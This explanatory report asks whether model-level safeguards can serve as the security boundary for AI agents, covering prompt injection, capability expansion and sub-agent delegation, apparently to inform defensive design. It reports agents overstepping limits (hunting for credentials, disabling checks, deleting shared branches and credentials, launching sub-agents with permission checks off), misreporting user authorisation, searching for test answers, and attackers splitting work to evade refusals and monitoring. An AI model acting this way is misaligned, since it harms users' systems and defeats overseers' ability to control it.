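# Whether model-level safeguards can serve as the security boundary for agentic AI systems

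## Agents, safeguards and what a security boundary is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It requests actions through tools such as a web browser, a command shell or an email account, reads the results, and requests further actions until it has an answer. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for a person to use, an agent produces text that makes other software act. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Practice has gone well beyond that. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's developers now routinely give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access the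 company would have rejected outright a year earlier.

To reduce the risk that an agent does damage with this access, developers can train the model to behave well and add filters to catch it when it does not. They can also build limits into the software around the model, so that some actions fail whatever the model requests.

A bookkeeper at a small firm might use an agent that can read and send the firm's email. The agent also controls a browser in which the bookkeeper has already logged in to the bank. The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the invoice that the printing supplier sent that morning.

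### The agent loop

The model takes in text and puts out text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else, including building the model's input and running its tool calls, so the model never touches the mailbox or the bank directly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an invoice agent would work in much the same way.

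The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one accepts, some facts about the environment, and then the bookkeeper's request. Software converts this text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new tokens one after another. The new tokens form either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as a search of today's mail for invoices. A tool call has no effect until the harness reads it and runs the search. The harness then appends the result to the prompt as text and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

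Over the next few passes, the model may request the attachment, then the bank's payment page, then an entry in the payment form. The loop stops when the model produces a message, such as a payment confirmation, instead of a tool call. Control then returns to the bookkeeper.

What the agent reads during a task generally stays in the prompt. Bolin notes that one turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and that Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it grows past a set length. A sentence from an email the agent opened early can therefore still affect a payment the agent requests much later. The loop is also useful to defenders, because ordinary software holds the model's request before the action is carried out and could refuse it.

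### Message roles and the single stream

Each item in the prompt has a role, a label for where it came from. A system message holds the standing rules, a user message holds the request, and a tool message holds whatever a tool returned. OpenAI adds a developer role for the company that builds a product on its models. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the four roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. For the invoice agent, a spending rule might be in the system message. The supplier's email and the bank's web page arrive as tool output, which ranks lowest.

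These labels resemble an operating system's permission levels, but they are part of the model's input and work only because developers train models to give higher roles precedence. An operating system checks a program's permissions in separate code that the program cannot alter. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, draws a comparison with databases. A programmer can pass a customer's name to a database so that the engine will never run it as a command, whatever characters it contains. Language models have no equivalent, since inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

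*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, describes the same condition, in which the model processes trusted and untrusted text together as one stream of tokens. The paper also explains why developers cannot simply forbid agents to act on what they read. An agent learns how to use an unfamiliar service from the service's documentation, and it follows links because a page points to them. The bookkeeper's agent could not pay the invoice without taking the amount and the account number from it.

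### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the agent but writes something that the agent will later read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. An attacker targeting the invoice agent would send the firm an email telling the agent to pay a different account or forward other mail.

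In direct prompt injection, the hostile instructions arrive in the user's own message. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies direct prompting attacks, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past the restrictions on its output), separately from indirect injection. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, distinguish the two by where separation first fails, which is between user and agent in direct attacks and often between agent and tool in indirect ones.

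The person who types a direct injection is not always the attacker. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving a prepared prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that its model-level defences use the user's intent as their reference, so a classifier has nothing anomalous to detect when the user typed the instruction.

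Injections have also become harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early attacks simply inserted a command, while the most effective real ones increasingly look like social engineering, with a plausible story and request. The invoice agent could receive a polite note about the supplier's new bank details, a trick that also works on human bookkeepers. Such attacks overlap with ordinary fraud, which doesn't need to give the agent any instructions. If the agent copies a false account number from a forged invoice, the money is lost even though the agent followed no hostile instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the more general point that even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could pass an attacker's data into a tool call.

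### Two kinds of protection

A model-level safeguard shapes or classifies a model's behaviour. Safety training is the most familiar example. Others include system prompt instructions, such as an instruction to confirm unusual payments; classifiers, which are models that sort text or actions into acceptable and unacceptable; and probes, which check a model's internal activity for warning signs.

A system-level control is a limit that software outside the model enforces. A sandbox confines the agent's programs to certain files and resources. An egress control restricts which outside addresses the system can contact. A restricted credential might let the invoice agent read mail but not send it. According to Anthropic, measures in the model influence what an agent tends to do, while measures in the environment determine what it can reach. If a password never enters the sandbox, the agent cannot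 leak it from there, whether a user, an attacker or the model's own error prompted the attempt.

The same rule can be both stated in the prompt and enforced by the system. The Codex harness writes a message into the prompt that describes the sandbox, including which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access. The sandbox separately enforces those limits on shell commands. It would still do so without the message, although the agent would waste time on commands that fail, whereas the message alone would only describe the limits. Bolin adds that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from elsewhere must supply their own guardrails. An agent can therefore have a sound system-level control on one tool and none on another.

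Classifiers are easy to put in the wrong group because many of them run outside the main model. In some systems, a separate model replaces the human reviewer and approves or blocks each action the agent proposes. The harness will not run a rejected action, but the verdict depends on how a learned model reads text that an attacker may have partly written. Different wording can produce a different verdict, and nobody can state in advance exactly which requests the reviewer will let through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using language models as checkers for these reasons. Filters on incoming text have a similar weakness. OpenAI finds that they do not usually catch fully developed injections, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

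A classifier counts as a model-level safeguard wherever it runs, because the wording of its input can change its result. An egress rule, by contrast, looks up an address in a list. The list may be too permissive and the code may have a bug, but persuasive wording in an email will not change the result of the lookup.

### What makes something a boundary

A security boundary is a line that an untrusted component must be unable to cross, whatever it tries, for a security claim to hold. The Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich has described it as a wall that code and data cannot pass unless a security policy authorises it. *Why do we call them trust boundaries, anyway?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, repeats this definition. For the invoice agent, the firm might want to claim that no payment can go to an account outside its list of approved suppliers, and the boundary would be whatever makes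 that claim true.

Whether Microsoft classes a Windows protection as a security boundary affects whether it plans to fix ways around it. One boundary on its published list prevents ordinary programs without administrator rights from accessing or tampering with the code and data of the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a researcher finds a way to do so and the flaw is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue a fix. A separate list covers defence-in-depth features, which add protection but may have limitations by design. This list includes User Account Control, which asks for an administrator's consent before a system-wide change. Microsoft does not by default issue a fix when someone gets around this feature.

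So a security boundary doesn't need a perfect record. People do break the Windows kernel boundary, but it is still a boundary because its makers promise it will hold against everything on the other side and treat any failure as a defect to repair. A safeguard without that commitment can still be useful as a defence-in-depth feature.

Every security boundary depends on a trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a design for agents in which the trusted computing base contains the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor, which checks every requested action against the policy before the action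 runs. Several pieces of software can share the monitor's job, such as a network proxy and a gateway in front of the tools, provided that together they intercept every relevant request and nothing can bypass them. The paper leaves the model out of the trusted computing base, but a system that relies on the model as its security boundary includes it.

A boundary may still fail, or an agent may do harm with access that the policy allows. In either case, the harm is limited by the agent's blast radius, which is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Anthropic divides risk into the chance of a failure and the size of the damage, and observes that better training has reduced the chance while wider access has increased the possible damage. David C suggests a blunt way to estimate the worst case from a successful prompt injection, which is to imagine giving the attacker the agent's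 tools directly. With the invoice agent's tools, the attacker would have the firm's whole mailbox and a live banking session. If the same model could only prepare payments for the bookkeeper to release, the blast radius would be much smaller.

### Where harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the dangers by who or what starts them. A user may misuse the agent, out of malice or carelessness. The bookkeeper could tell it to split a large payment to stay under an approval limit, or to run something the bookkeeper does not understand.

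The model may also misbehave when nobody has asked it to do harm. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. With no attacker involved, the assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. An invoice agent with a similar failing might find that the supplier is not on the approved list and add it.

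The remaining source is an outside attacker, who may use prompt injection or may attack the harness and tools by conventional means. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises one minor tool in its workflow and gains all the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

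A protection can work well against one of these sources and poorly against another. Training a model to distrust the contents of emails, for example, does little to stop a malicious user, while a cap on payments limits the loss from all three sources.

### The question and the competing answers

People disagree about whether model-level safeguards can serve as the security boundary for an agent or whether that boundary must lie in controls outside the model. The answer depends on how reliable models can become against determined attackers, whether rules outside the model can express what users want, and whether outside controls can contain agents capable enough to look for gaps in them.

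One answer is to rely on a sufficiently capable and well-trained model, supported by classifiers, to keep the system secure, much as a company relies on a trusted employee. On this view, the model can do so because it can judge whether a payment makes sense in context. OpenAI, which itself combines training with limits outside the model, expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human agent would, but adds that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

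*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the opposite position, that the model should be treated as untrusted. Designers should assume nothing about how the model will behave, just as operating system designers assume nothing about the programs that will run on it, and should enforce every guarantee outside the model. A robust model leaves less for the other defences to stop, but the security claim must not depend on the model alone.

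Others want layered defenses, starting with the agent's environment. Anthropic says its engineers first set hard limits on what the agent can reach, then use training and classifiers to address the harm that remains possible within those limits. Where a product cannot have strong outside controls, it has to rely more on model-level safeguards.

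## How an agent gains capabilities it was not given

The bookkeeper's agent has two tools, an email account and a browser. An agent can use one tool to obtain another, often in the course of an ordinary task, so a list of what these two tools do would understate what the agent can do.

### The browser as a general-purpose tool

A reviewer can look up every function of a calendar tool, but a browser gives an agent the functions of every site it can open. Any site with a login page or a form becomes a tool, even though it doesn't appear in the agent's tool list. Some sites run code that a visitor types in, others store files or pass on messages, and several offer AI models that the agent can prompt as a person would.

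Having to register doesn't necessarily stop an agent. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the founder of a browser-agent company, reports that current agents can complete account sign-ups and checkouts when the process is short. Where the user already has an account, the agent may not need to sign up, because it works in the user's logged-in browser with the user's full privileges, which can cover banking, email and company systems at once.

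Browsers normally stop one site from reading another site's data. An agent gets around this separation by reading both pages, as its user would. *AgentTell* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks, examines the consequences when no attacker is involved. In one scenario, the agent opens a list on one site and learns that the user is a minutes secretary. The fact stays in the agent's context and can affect its choices on the next site, whose owner may then infer the fact from those choices.

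Restricting one tool may achieve little if the agent can reach the same service through its browser. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a product that combined browsers, a terminal and connectors to services such as Gmail. The connectors were read-only, but the agent could act on those services if the user logged in through the browser. A reviewer who checked only the Gmail connector would therefore have underestimated what the agent could do when its browser was logged in to Gmail. The agent could also download a file in the browser, change it in the terminal and open the result in the browser.

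Some web pages, such as consent screens, let a user give one service access to another. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text planted in web pages led browser agents to authorise access their task had never mentioned. When the researchers added a gate to check these requests, the agents still submitted them in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every one. An attacker wrote the text in these tests, but the approval button works the same way for an agent that comes across it while trying to finish a task.

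Limiting the browser to approved sites reduces the number of services an agent can reach but leaves every function of those services available. Anthropic encountered this problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork's network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's API, which the product needs to run, but the same address also accepted file uploads to any Anthropic account. The company now thinks of an allowed domain as a "capability grant" that covers every function behind it.

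### Code, credentials, settings and saved notes

An agent that can write and run code can build a tool it lacks. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) gives a first-hand example. Willison, a software developer, gave Claude Code a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar and a one-line request to look for the cause, then left the room. When Willison came back, the agent was opening browser windows, though nobody had asked for browser automation. It had written its own method for taking screenshots of them, edited the application's pages so that the faulty dialog opened by itself, and built a small web server to collect measurements from the page.

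Partway through the session, a safeguard switched the model from Claude Fable 5 to an Opus model. The Opus model continued with the same methods because they were in the transcript, and it fixed the bug. Willison concludes that a coding agent can do anything its user could do by typing commands into a terminal.

An agent can also gain capabilities by finding credentials. A password or access token carries its own permissions, and the service that checks it often cannot identify who is presenting it. An agent that finds a token while looking for something else gains the access that token grants. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file. It instead read all the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep secrets, and leaked live passwords.

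An agent may also be able to change its own limits, since its permission settings are often in a file on the machine where it works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists actions that the product blocks by default, including editing the agent's own permission settings, disabling logging and installing access keys or scheduled jobs. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring inside the company caught rare cases of the model working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started sub-agents (further model instances that do part of a task) with permission checks disabled. These events made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a low rate that would still allow for up to a hundred events in a million completions.

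Finally, an agent can leave something for later sessions, such as a note, a memory entry or a scheduled task. After the scrollbar session, Willison asked for a report on every trick the agent had used, with runnable code. Any later agent that reads the report starts with abilities the first one had to work out.

Saved text can also gain authority after the agent writes it. Suppose the bookkeeper once tells the agent to skip the check on a small payment, and the agent saves a note that small payments to this supplier need no check. A month later, the agent may treat the note as a rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store something from "activation authority", the right of stored material to influence a later decision. The paper argues that a saved shortcut's success shows it is useful but does not authorize its wider use.

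*When Context Gets Root* (2026) defines the problem formally, using the message roles that rank system above user and user above tool. Let P(c) be the level at which content c first reached the model, and P′(c) the level at which the harness presents it later. Privilege has escalated if P′(c) > P(c). This happens, for example, when an agent copies text from a web page into its notes and the harness loads those notes into the next session as part of the user's message. Even if no harmful action follows, a model trained to give precedence to higher roles will now give the web page's text more weight than it should.

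### Authorised steps with an unauthorised result

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines semantic privilege escalation as a sequence of tool calls in which each call's effect is within what the agent may do, but their combined effect exceeds the intended scope of its authorisation. An access check that evaluates one call at a time will pass them all. Conventional privilege escalation typically exploits a software flaw, but semantic privilege escalation can occur even when the software works perfectly.

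The invoice task could develop this way if the printing supplier had moved its invoices to an online portal and changed banks. Each row in the table adds to what the agent could already do.

| What the agent does | What it can now do |
|---|---|
| Starts with the firm's email and a browser logged in to the bank | Read and send mail, use websites, make payments to approved suppliers |
| Registers at the supplier's portal and confirms through a link sent to the mailbox | Open accounts at other services that ask only for a working email address |
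| Uploads the invoice to a website that runs scripts, to convert the file | Run code and store files outside the firm |
| Searches the firm's shared drive for the purchase order and comes across a login for the accounting system | Read and change the firm's accounts |
| Adds the supplier's new bank account to the approved list | Pay accounts that were not on the original list |
| Schedules the payment to repeat each month | Move money after the session has ended |

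The second row already depends on both tools, because the browser fills in the registration form and the mailbox receives the link. If C₀ is the set of capabilities on the reviewer's list, then C₁ is C₀ plus everything an agent with C₀ can obtain, C₂ is C₁ plus everything an agent with C₁ can obtain, and so on until nothing new is added. The firm is exposed to the whole final set, not just C₀. tianpan.co's *Tool Composition Sandbox Escape* (2026), an engineer's blog post, uses the mathematical term closure for this set. Ten tools allow 100,000 possible sequences of five calls. Most are useless, but nobody reviews each one to find those that aren't.

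Even if the bookkeeper had permission to take every step in the table, the firm may still object to the combined result, because the agent has both registered a new supplier and released the payment. Many companies give these jobs to different people so that nobody can invent a supplier and then pay it. FINOS's *Authorization bypass and tool-chain privilege escalation*, an entry in a finance-industry threat catalogue, lists bypassing this segregation of duties as a threat from agents, along with chains of authorised calls that end in an unauthorised outcome.

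Standing permissions make it easier for an agent to chain tools in ways the user did not intend. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user working on a sales project tells the system always to allow file searches. The user has the sales folder in mind, but the permission records only the name of the tool, so the agent later uses it to search the entire home directory. It then sends sensitive files from there with an email tool that the user had also approved.

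Researchers disagree about whether a sequence of actions can escalate privilege when none of its individual actions does. *Conflux* (2026) defines escalation as a property of a single action. An action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacks the right to perform it, and a sequence escalates only if at least one of its actions does. Suppose an email from the supplier caused the agent to edit the approved list. The edit would count as escalation because the supplier has no right to make it. If only the bookkeeper had influenced the steps, and had the right to take each one, there would be no escalation, whatever the steps' combined effect.

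This definition has the advantage that software can apply it as each action happens, provided it has a reliable record of who influenced what. Chu's definition is closer to what the firm is worried about, but someone must be able to say what the intended scope was, and the bookkeeper who typed one sentence about an invoice never specified it. Chu also classes this kind of escalation as an attack, although the definition does not require an attacker and the best-documented cases did not involve one.

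### Overeager agents

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour and has published several examples adapted from it. In one, an agent ran into an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking for permission, began systematically searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Another agent wanted to share a script for debugging and wrote a command to post it on GitHub's text-sharing service, outside the company. A third tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check, and ran the command again with the check switched off.

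In another case from the log, an agent overreached without gaining any new access. A user asked it to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on one machine.

These cases arose during ordinary tasks, without an attacker. Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve. The company distinguishes this from honest mistakes, in which an agent misjudges how much damage an action could do, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It built a separate permission reviewer to block both. Anthropic selected the cases in the log from its own records and gave no total number of sessions, so the log shows that agents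 do these things but can't be used to estimate how often.

### Why wanted and unwanted expansion look alike

Users often want an agent to decide for itself how to finish a task. Willison had not asked for any of the tools the agent built, but watched "in fascination" as it used them, and ended up with a working fix. The experience also convinced Willison that the agent needed to be locked down, because the same resourcefulness would help an attacker who redirected it.

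At one point in the scrollbar session, macOS blocked the agent's attempt to identify a browser window, and the agent wrote different code that obtained the same information. In the search for tokens, the agent in Anthropic's log hit an authentication error and looked for a different credential. In both cases, the agent had a goal and met an obstacle, and there appeared to be a way around it. Task completion doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because an unauthorised token would also have let the agent finish its task.

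The difference lies mostly in facts that the task does not contain, such as who issued the token and for what job, whether other people depend on the system, and whether the user regards the script as confidential. A new employee would pick up some of this from colleagues, but the agent has only its prompt and whatever it has read so far. Even Anthropic's permission reviewer, whose only job is to judge such actions, makes mistakes. In most of its errors, it identifies the dangerous step but wrongly accepts something the user said earlier as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

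Missing information does not explain every case. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goal, and that analysis of the model's internal activity indicates it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. The company also found recklessness, meaning harmful action in narrow pursuit of a task, when it investigated the 2026 incidents in which its models acted against real systems during evaluations.

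Training can help a model respect a limit that it can already represent. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 takes substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. But it also observes that more capable models, while making fewer mistakes, are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. One of its models searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

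### How often agents exceed their scope

The most direct measurements come from coding agents. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) presents 500 scenarios in which an agent can complete a harmless request without overstepping. An action counts as overeager if the prompt did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a location marked in advance as sensitive. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files are junk, and one holds the only copy of a set of production credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

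Across the full benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing. The model was the same, so the gap comes from the software around it. The agents ran with permission classifiers disabled, so the figures do not describe Claude Code with its reviewer on. The figures may also be somewhat high, because when a person rechecked a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged were acceptable. These errors all fell in one type of scenario, which was among the most frequently flagged in the main results.

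The same study tested whether stating the limits helps. In 76 paired scenarios, the researchers removed the prompt passage that spelled out what the user had agreed to. The rate in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. The researchers suspect that agents follow the wording of such a passage rather than work out the limits from the task. The effect was much weaker in a more varied set of scenarios, where the gap for GLM-4.6 was 2.6 percentage points.

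*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested how eleven models choose among tools they already have. Each of the 544 simulated tasks came with six tools. Any of them could do the job, but three had far more power than the task needed. In a task to change one employee's manager, for example, the agent could go through the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. Six of the models chose a more powerful tool too early in over 30% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%.

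Agents chose powerful tools more often when ordinary ones failed. The researchers made each ordinary tool return a temporary error on its first use, although a second try would have worked. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The agent in Anthropic's log that searched for tokens had also just encountered an error.

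Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the tasks on eight models with a label on each tool showing how powerful it was. The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but for most models they mainly delayed that use until each ordinary tool had failed once. Combining labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool worked better. In the best configuration, the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. The researchers recommend labels as a complement to enforcement.

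Little research measures whether agents take unrequested actions on harmless tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review from July, found only one paper that did. Work on browser and computer-use agents tends to measure related problems, such as leaks between sites in *AgentTell* or planted text in *The Agent Clicks Approve*. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) comes closer by giving agents on a simulated Ubuntu desktop entirely benign instructions for tasks whose harm becomes apparent only during execution. But it scores whether an action was harmful, and an agent can far exceed its instructions without causing harm. For example, an invoice agent that opened three new accounts to pay one bill correctly could pass such a test.

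## When an agent prompts other model instances

An agent can also use its tools to reach another model instance, which may have tools and permissions of its own. ARC Evals, a group that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, saw a model propose this before GPT-4's release in March 2023. The group had told the model to get an account at a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. The model hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to open the account. When the login page presented another puzzle, the model wrote, "I can delegate this task to another instance of myself." According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a researcher replaced that line with a reminder that the worker could solve the puzzle, so the model never called on another instance.

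A second copy of the model would not have helped, since it could not process images either. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* explains in a footnote that the test program already let the model run code and delegate to copies of itself, so the model did not come up with delegation on its own. OpenAI reported that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating autonomously.

Coding agents now commonly delegate tasks. A parent agent writes a task, the harness starts a sub-agent to work on it, and the sub-agent's answer goes back to the parent.

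### What another instance adds

The most direct benefit an agent gets from prompting another instance is a way to do things it isn't permitted to do itself. If each agent in a system has its own tools, the agent can ask another that has permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisations, describes a variant in which the agent configures and launches the helper itself. This works only if the system lets agents start sub-agents. Claude Mythos 5.1 did this in the rare cases when it started sub-agents with permission checks disabled.

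The second instance may also have weaker safeguards. It could be a different model, or the same model with different filters and standing instructions. An agent with a browser can prompt another model without a sub-agent tool by typing into a chat box on a website. The firm's harness would record this as filling in a form, and the chatbot's owner would decide what it may do.

In *Claude Hacked Its Own Chat Session. Here's What Happened Next*, the pseudonymous blogger ithiria894 describes giving Claude Code control of a browser and asking whether it could find its own session among the open tabs and type into it. It could, and the text arrived in the same conversation labelled as a message from the user. The page had no way of distinguishing the agent's typing from the user's. This is one person's account of behavior they had asked for, and no second instance was involved.

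A new instance also starts with a fresh context. If the parent has refused a request, or its harness has attached a warning to a suspicious web page, the sub-agent sees neither unless the parent passes them on. It may not see the purpose of the work either. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave these to Claude sub-agents. The division got past both the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Fresh contexts are useful to developers because they keep the details of a subtask out of the parent's prompt, but they require many more tokens. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* puts the usual token use at three to ten times that of a single agent on an equivalent task.

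Finally, many instances can work at once, although the benefit is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 45 coordinating agents found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working independently found 21. But the coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the vulnerabilities they found were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. Within the same code, both groups found similar numbers of vulnerabilities per token. Anderson expects parallel work to matter more in a real attack, where it lets the attacker do more before the defenders respond.

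Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, so a second instance is a weak check on the first. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a shared programming project, 18 created a branch with the same name.

### How the parent's request becomes the user's

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent reads on a web page that the printing supplier has changed banks. The agent starts a sub-agent and tells it to update the supplier's account number in the approved list. The harness builds a new prompt for the sub-agent, with this task where a person's request would normally go. As Anthropic explains, inside the sub-agent "the orchestrator's instruction is the user message", so the task looks fully authorised. Nothing in the sub-agent's prompt would show that the bookkeeper never asked for the change.

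The sub-agent may then give the user's message priority, as its developers intended. The text has risen from the tool level to the user level, as it does when a harness reloads an agent's notes as part of the user's message. *When Context Gets Root* reports that attacks based on such changes of level achieved all 13 of their objectives on all six coding-agent harnesses tested.

The service that receives a tool call may also be unable to identify the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which the parent agent summarises the user's task and gives part of it to a sub-agent, which calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. The accounting system in the example could confirm that one of the firm's agents was calling, but could not check whether the bookkeeper wanted the change.

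Security engineers call a program in the sub-agent's position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority gets it to act on their behalf. Language models are easily confused this way because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out, developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

Training models to work together may make this worse. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training models as sub-agents was an important reason its agents deferred to one another in the evaluations where they set up an unauthorised message board. Training away this deference entirely would be hard, because a sub-agent that doubted every instruction from its parent agent would be of little use.

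### Checks at the handoff

Anthropic runs Claude Code's permission reviewer at both ends of a handoff and on the sub-agent's own actions. When the parent delegates, the reviewer can still see what the person typed, so it can compare the proposed task with the original request and refuse. In the invoice example, it would compare the bookkeeper's request to pay a bill with a proposal to edit the list of approved suppliers. If the first check came when the sub-agent tried to make the edit, the user message would be the parent's instruction to make it.

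The second check comes when the sub-agent finishes, because a harmless task can go wrong if the sub-agent reads a hostile page. The reviewer goes through everything the sub-agent did. If something looks wrong, the harness adds a security warning to the results but still delivers them. By then the sub-agent's actions have taken effect, and how much attention the warning gets depends on the parent model.

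Both checks are model-level safeguards. The reviewer let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for handoffs. The reviewer's usual mistake about consent could also occur when it compares a delegated task with the user's request.

A parent agent can use a sub-agent as a quarantine, letting it read an untrusted web page and return only a few facts, such as an amount and a due date. But Anthropic warns that if the parent trusts these facts more than a raw web page because they came from "us", an attacker who has misled the sub-agent benefits from the extra trust.

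Models vary in how well they notice a bad source. In one experiment in Anthropic's multi-agent study, a Claude model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the model that any source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful model could identify the lying scout by comparing them. A parent agent that sent a single sub-agent to read a single page would have no other report to compare with.

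### Whose permissions the sub-agent should use

Another approach is to stop the handoff from adding any authority. Suppose the firm splits its work between two agents. A research agent reads web pages and may draft email but not send it, because anyone could have written the pages it reads. A mail agent may draft and send email. The research agent reads a page and then asks the mail agent to send the firm's payment records to an outside address.

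If the mail agent keeps its own permissions, the email goes out. Every access check passes, because the mail agent is allowed to send email. The firm deliberately withheld that permission from the agent that reads the web, but the handoff lets that agent send email through the mail agent anyway.

The alternative is to let the mail agent use only the permissions held by everyone who influenced the task.

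| | Draft email | Send email |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Yes | Yes |
| Research agent | Yes | No |
| Mail agent | Yes | Yes |
| Mail agent, working on the research agent's request | Yes | No |

The mail agent can now save a draft, and the bookkeeper can read it before deciding whether to send it. However, the table omits the person who wrote the web page. That person also influenced the task and has no permissions at the firm, so including them would prevent the mail agent from even saving the draft.

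*Conflux* states the rule formally. Let P(u, a) mean that u may perform action a, where u is a principal, meaning a person or agent whose information can influence an action. For a set X of principals, the permitted actions are

Permitted(X) = {a : P(u, a) holds for every u in X}.

If Y contains everyone in X and perhaps others, then Permitted(Y) is a subset of Permitted(X). Reading one more page can therefore remove permissions but never add them. This makes the rule safe, but it also limits what an agent can do when its job is to read what strangers have written.

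*DelegateGuard* (2026) uses a trusted component to turn the user's authorisation into a record of the purpose, the permitted operations and destinations, and how far agents may delegate the work. Each handoff can narrow this authorisation but not widen it, and a reference monitor outside the model checks every operation that moves data. A research agent without the right to send email could not give that right to a mail agent, even if the mail agent may send email in its other work.

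Several 2026 proposals share this principle of narrowing permissions at each handoff. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls it a "shared design intuition" among a few early sources and cautions against treating it as settled consensus. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds that each agent's authority should be cryptographically traceable to a grant from a human. The accounting system could then identify whose authority the sub-agent was using, but an attacker could still trick a properly authorised agent into misusing it.

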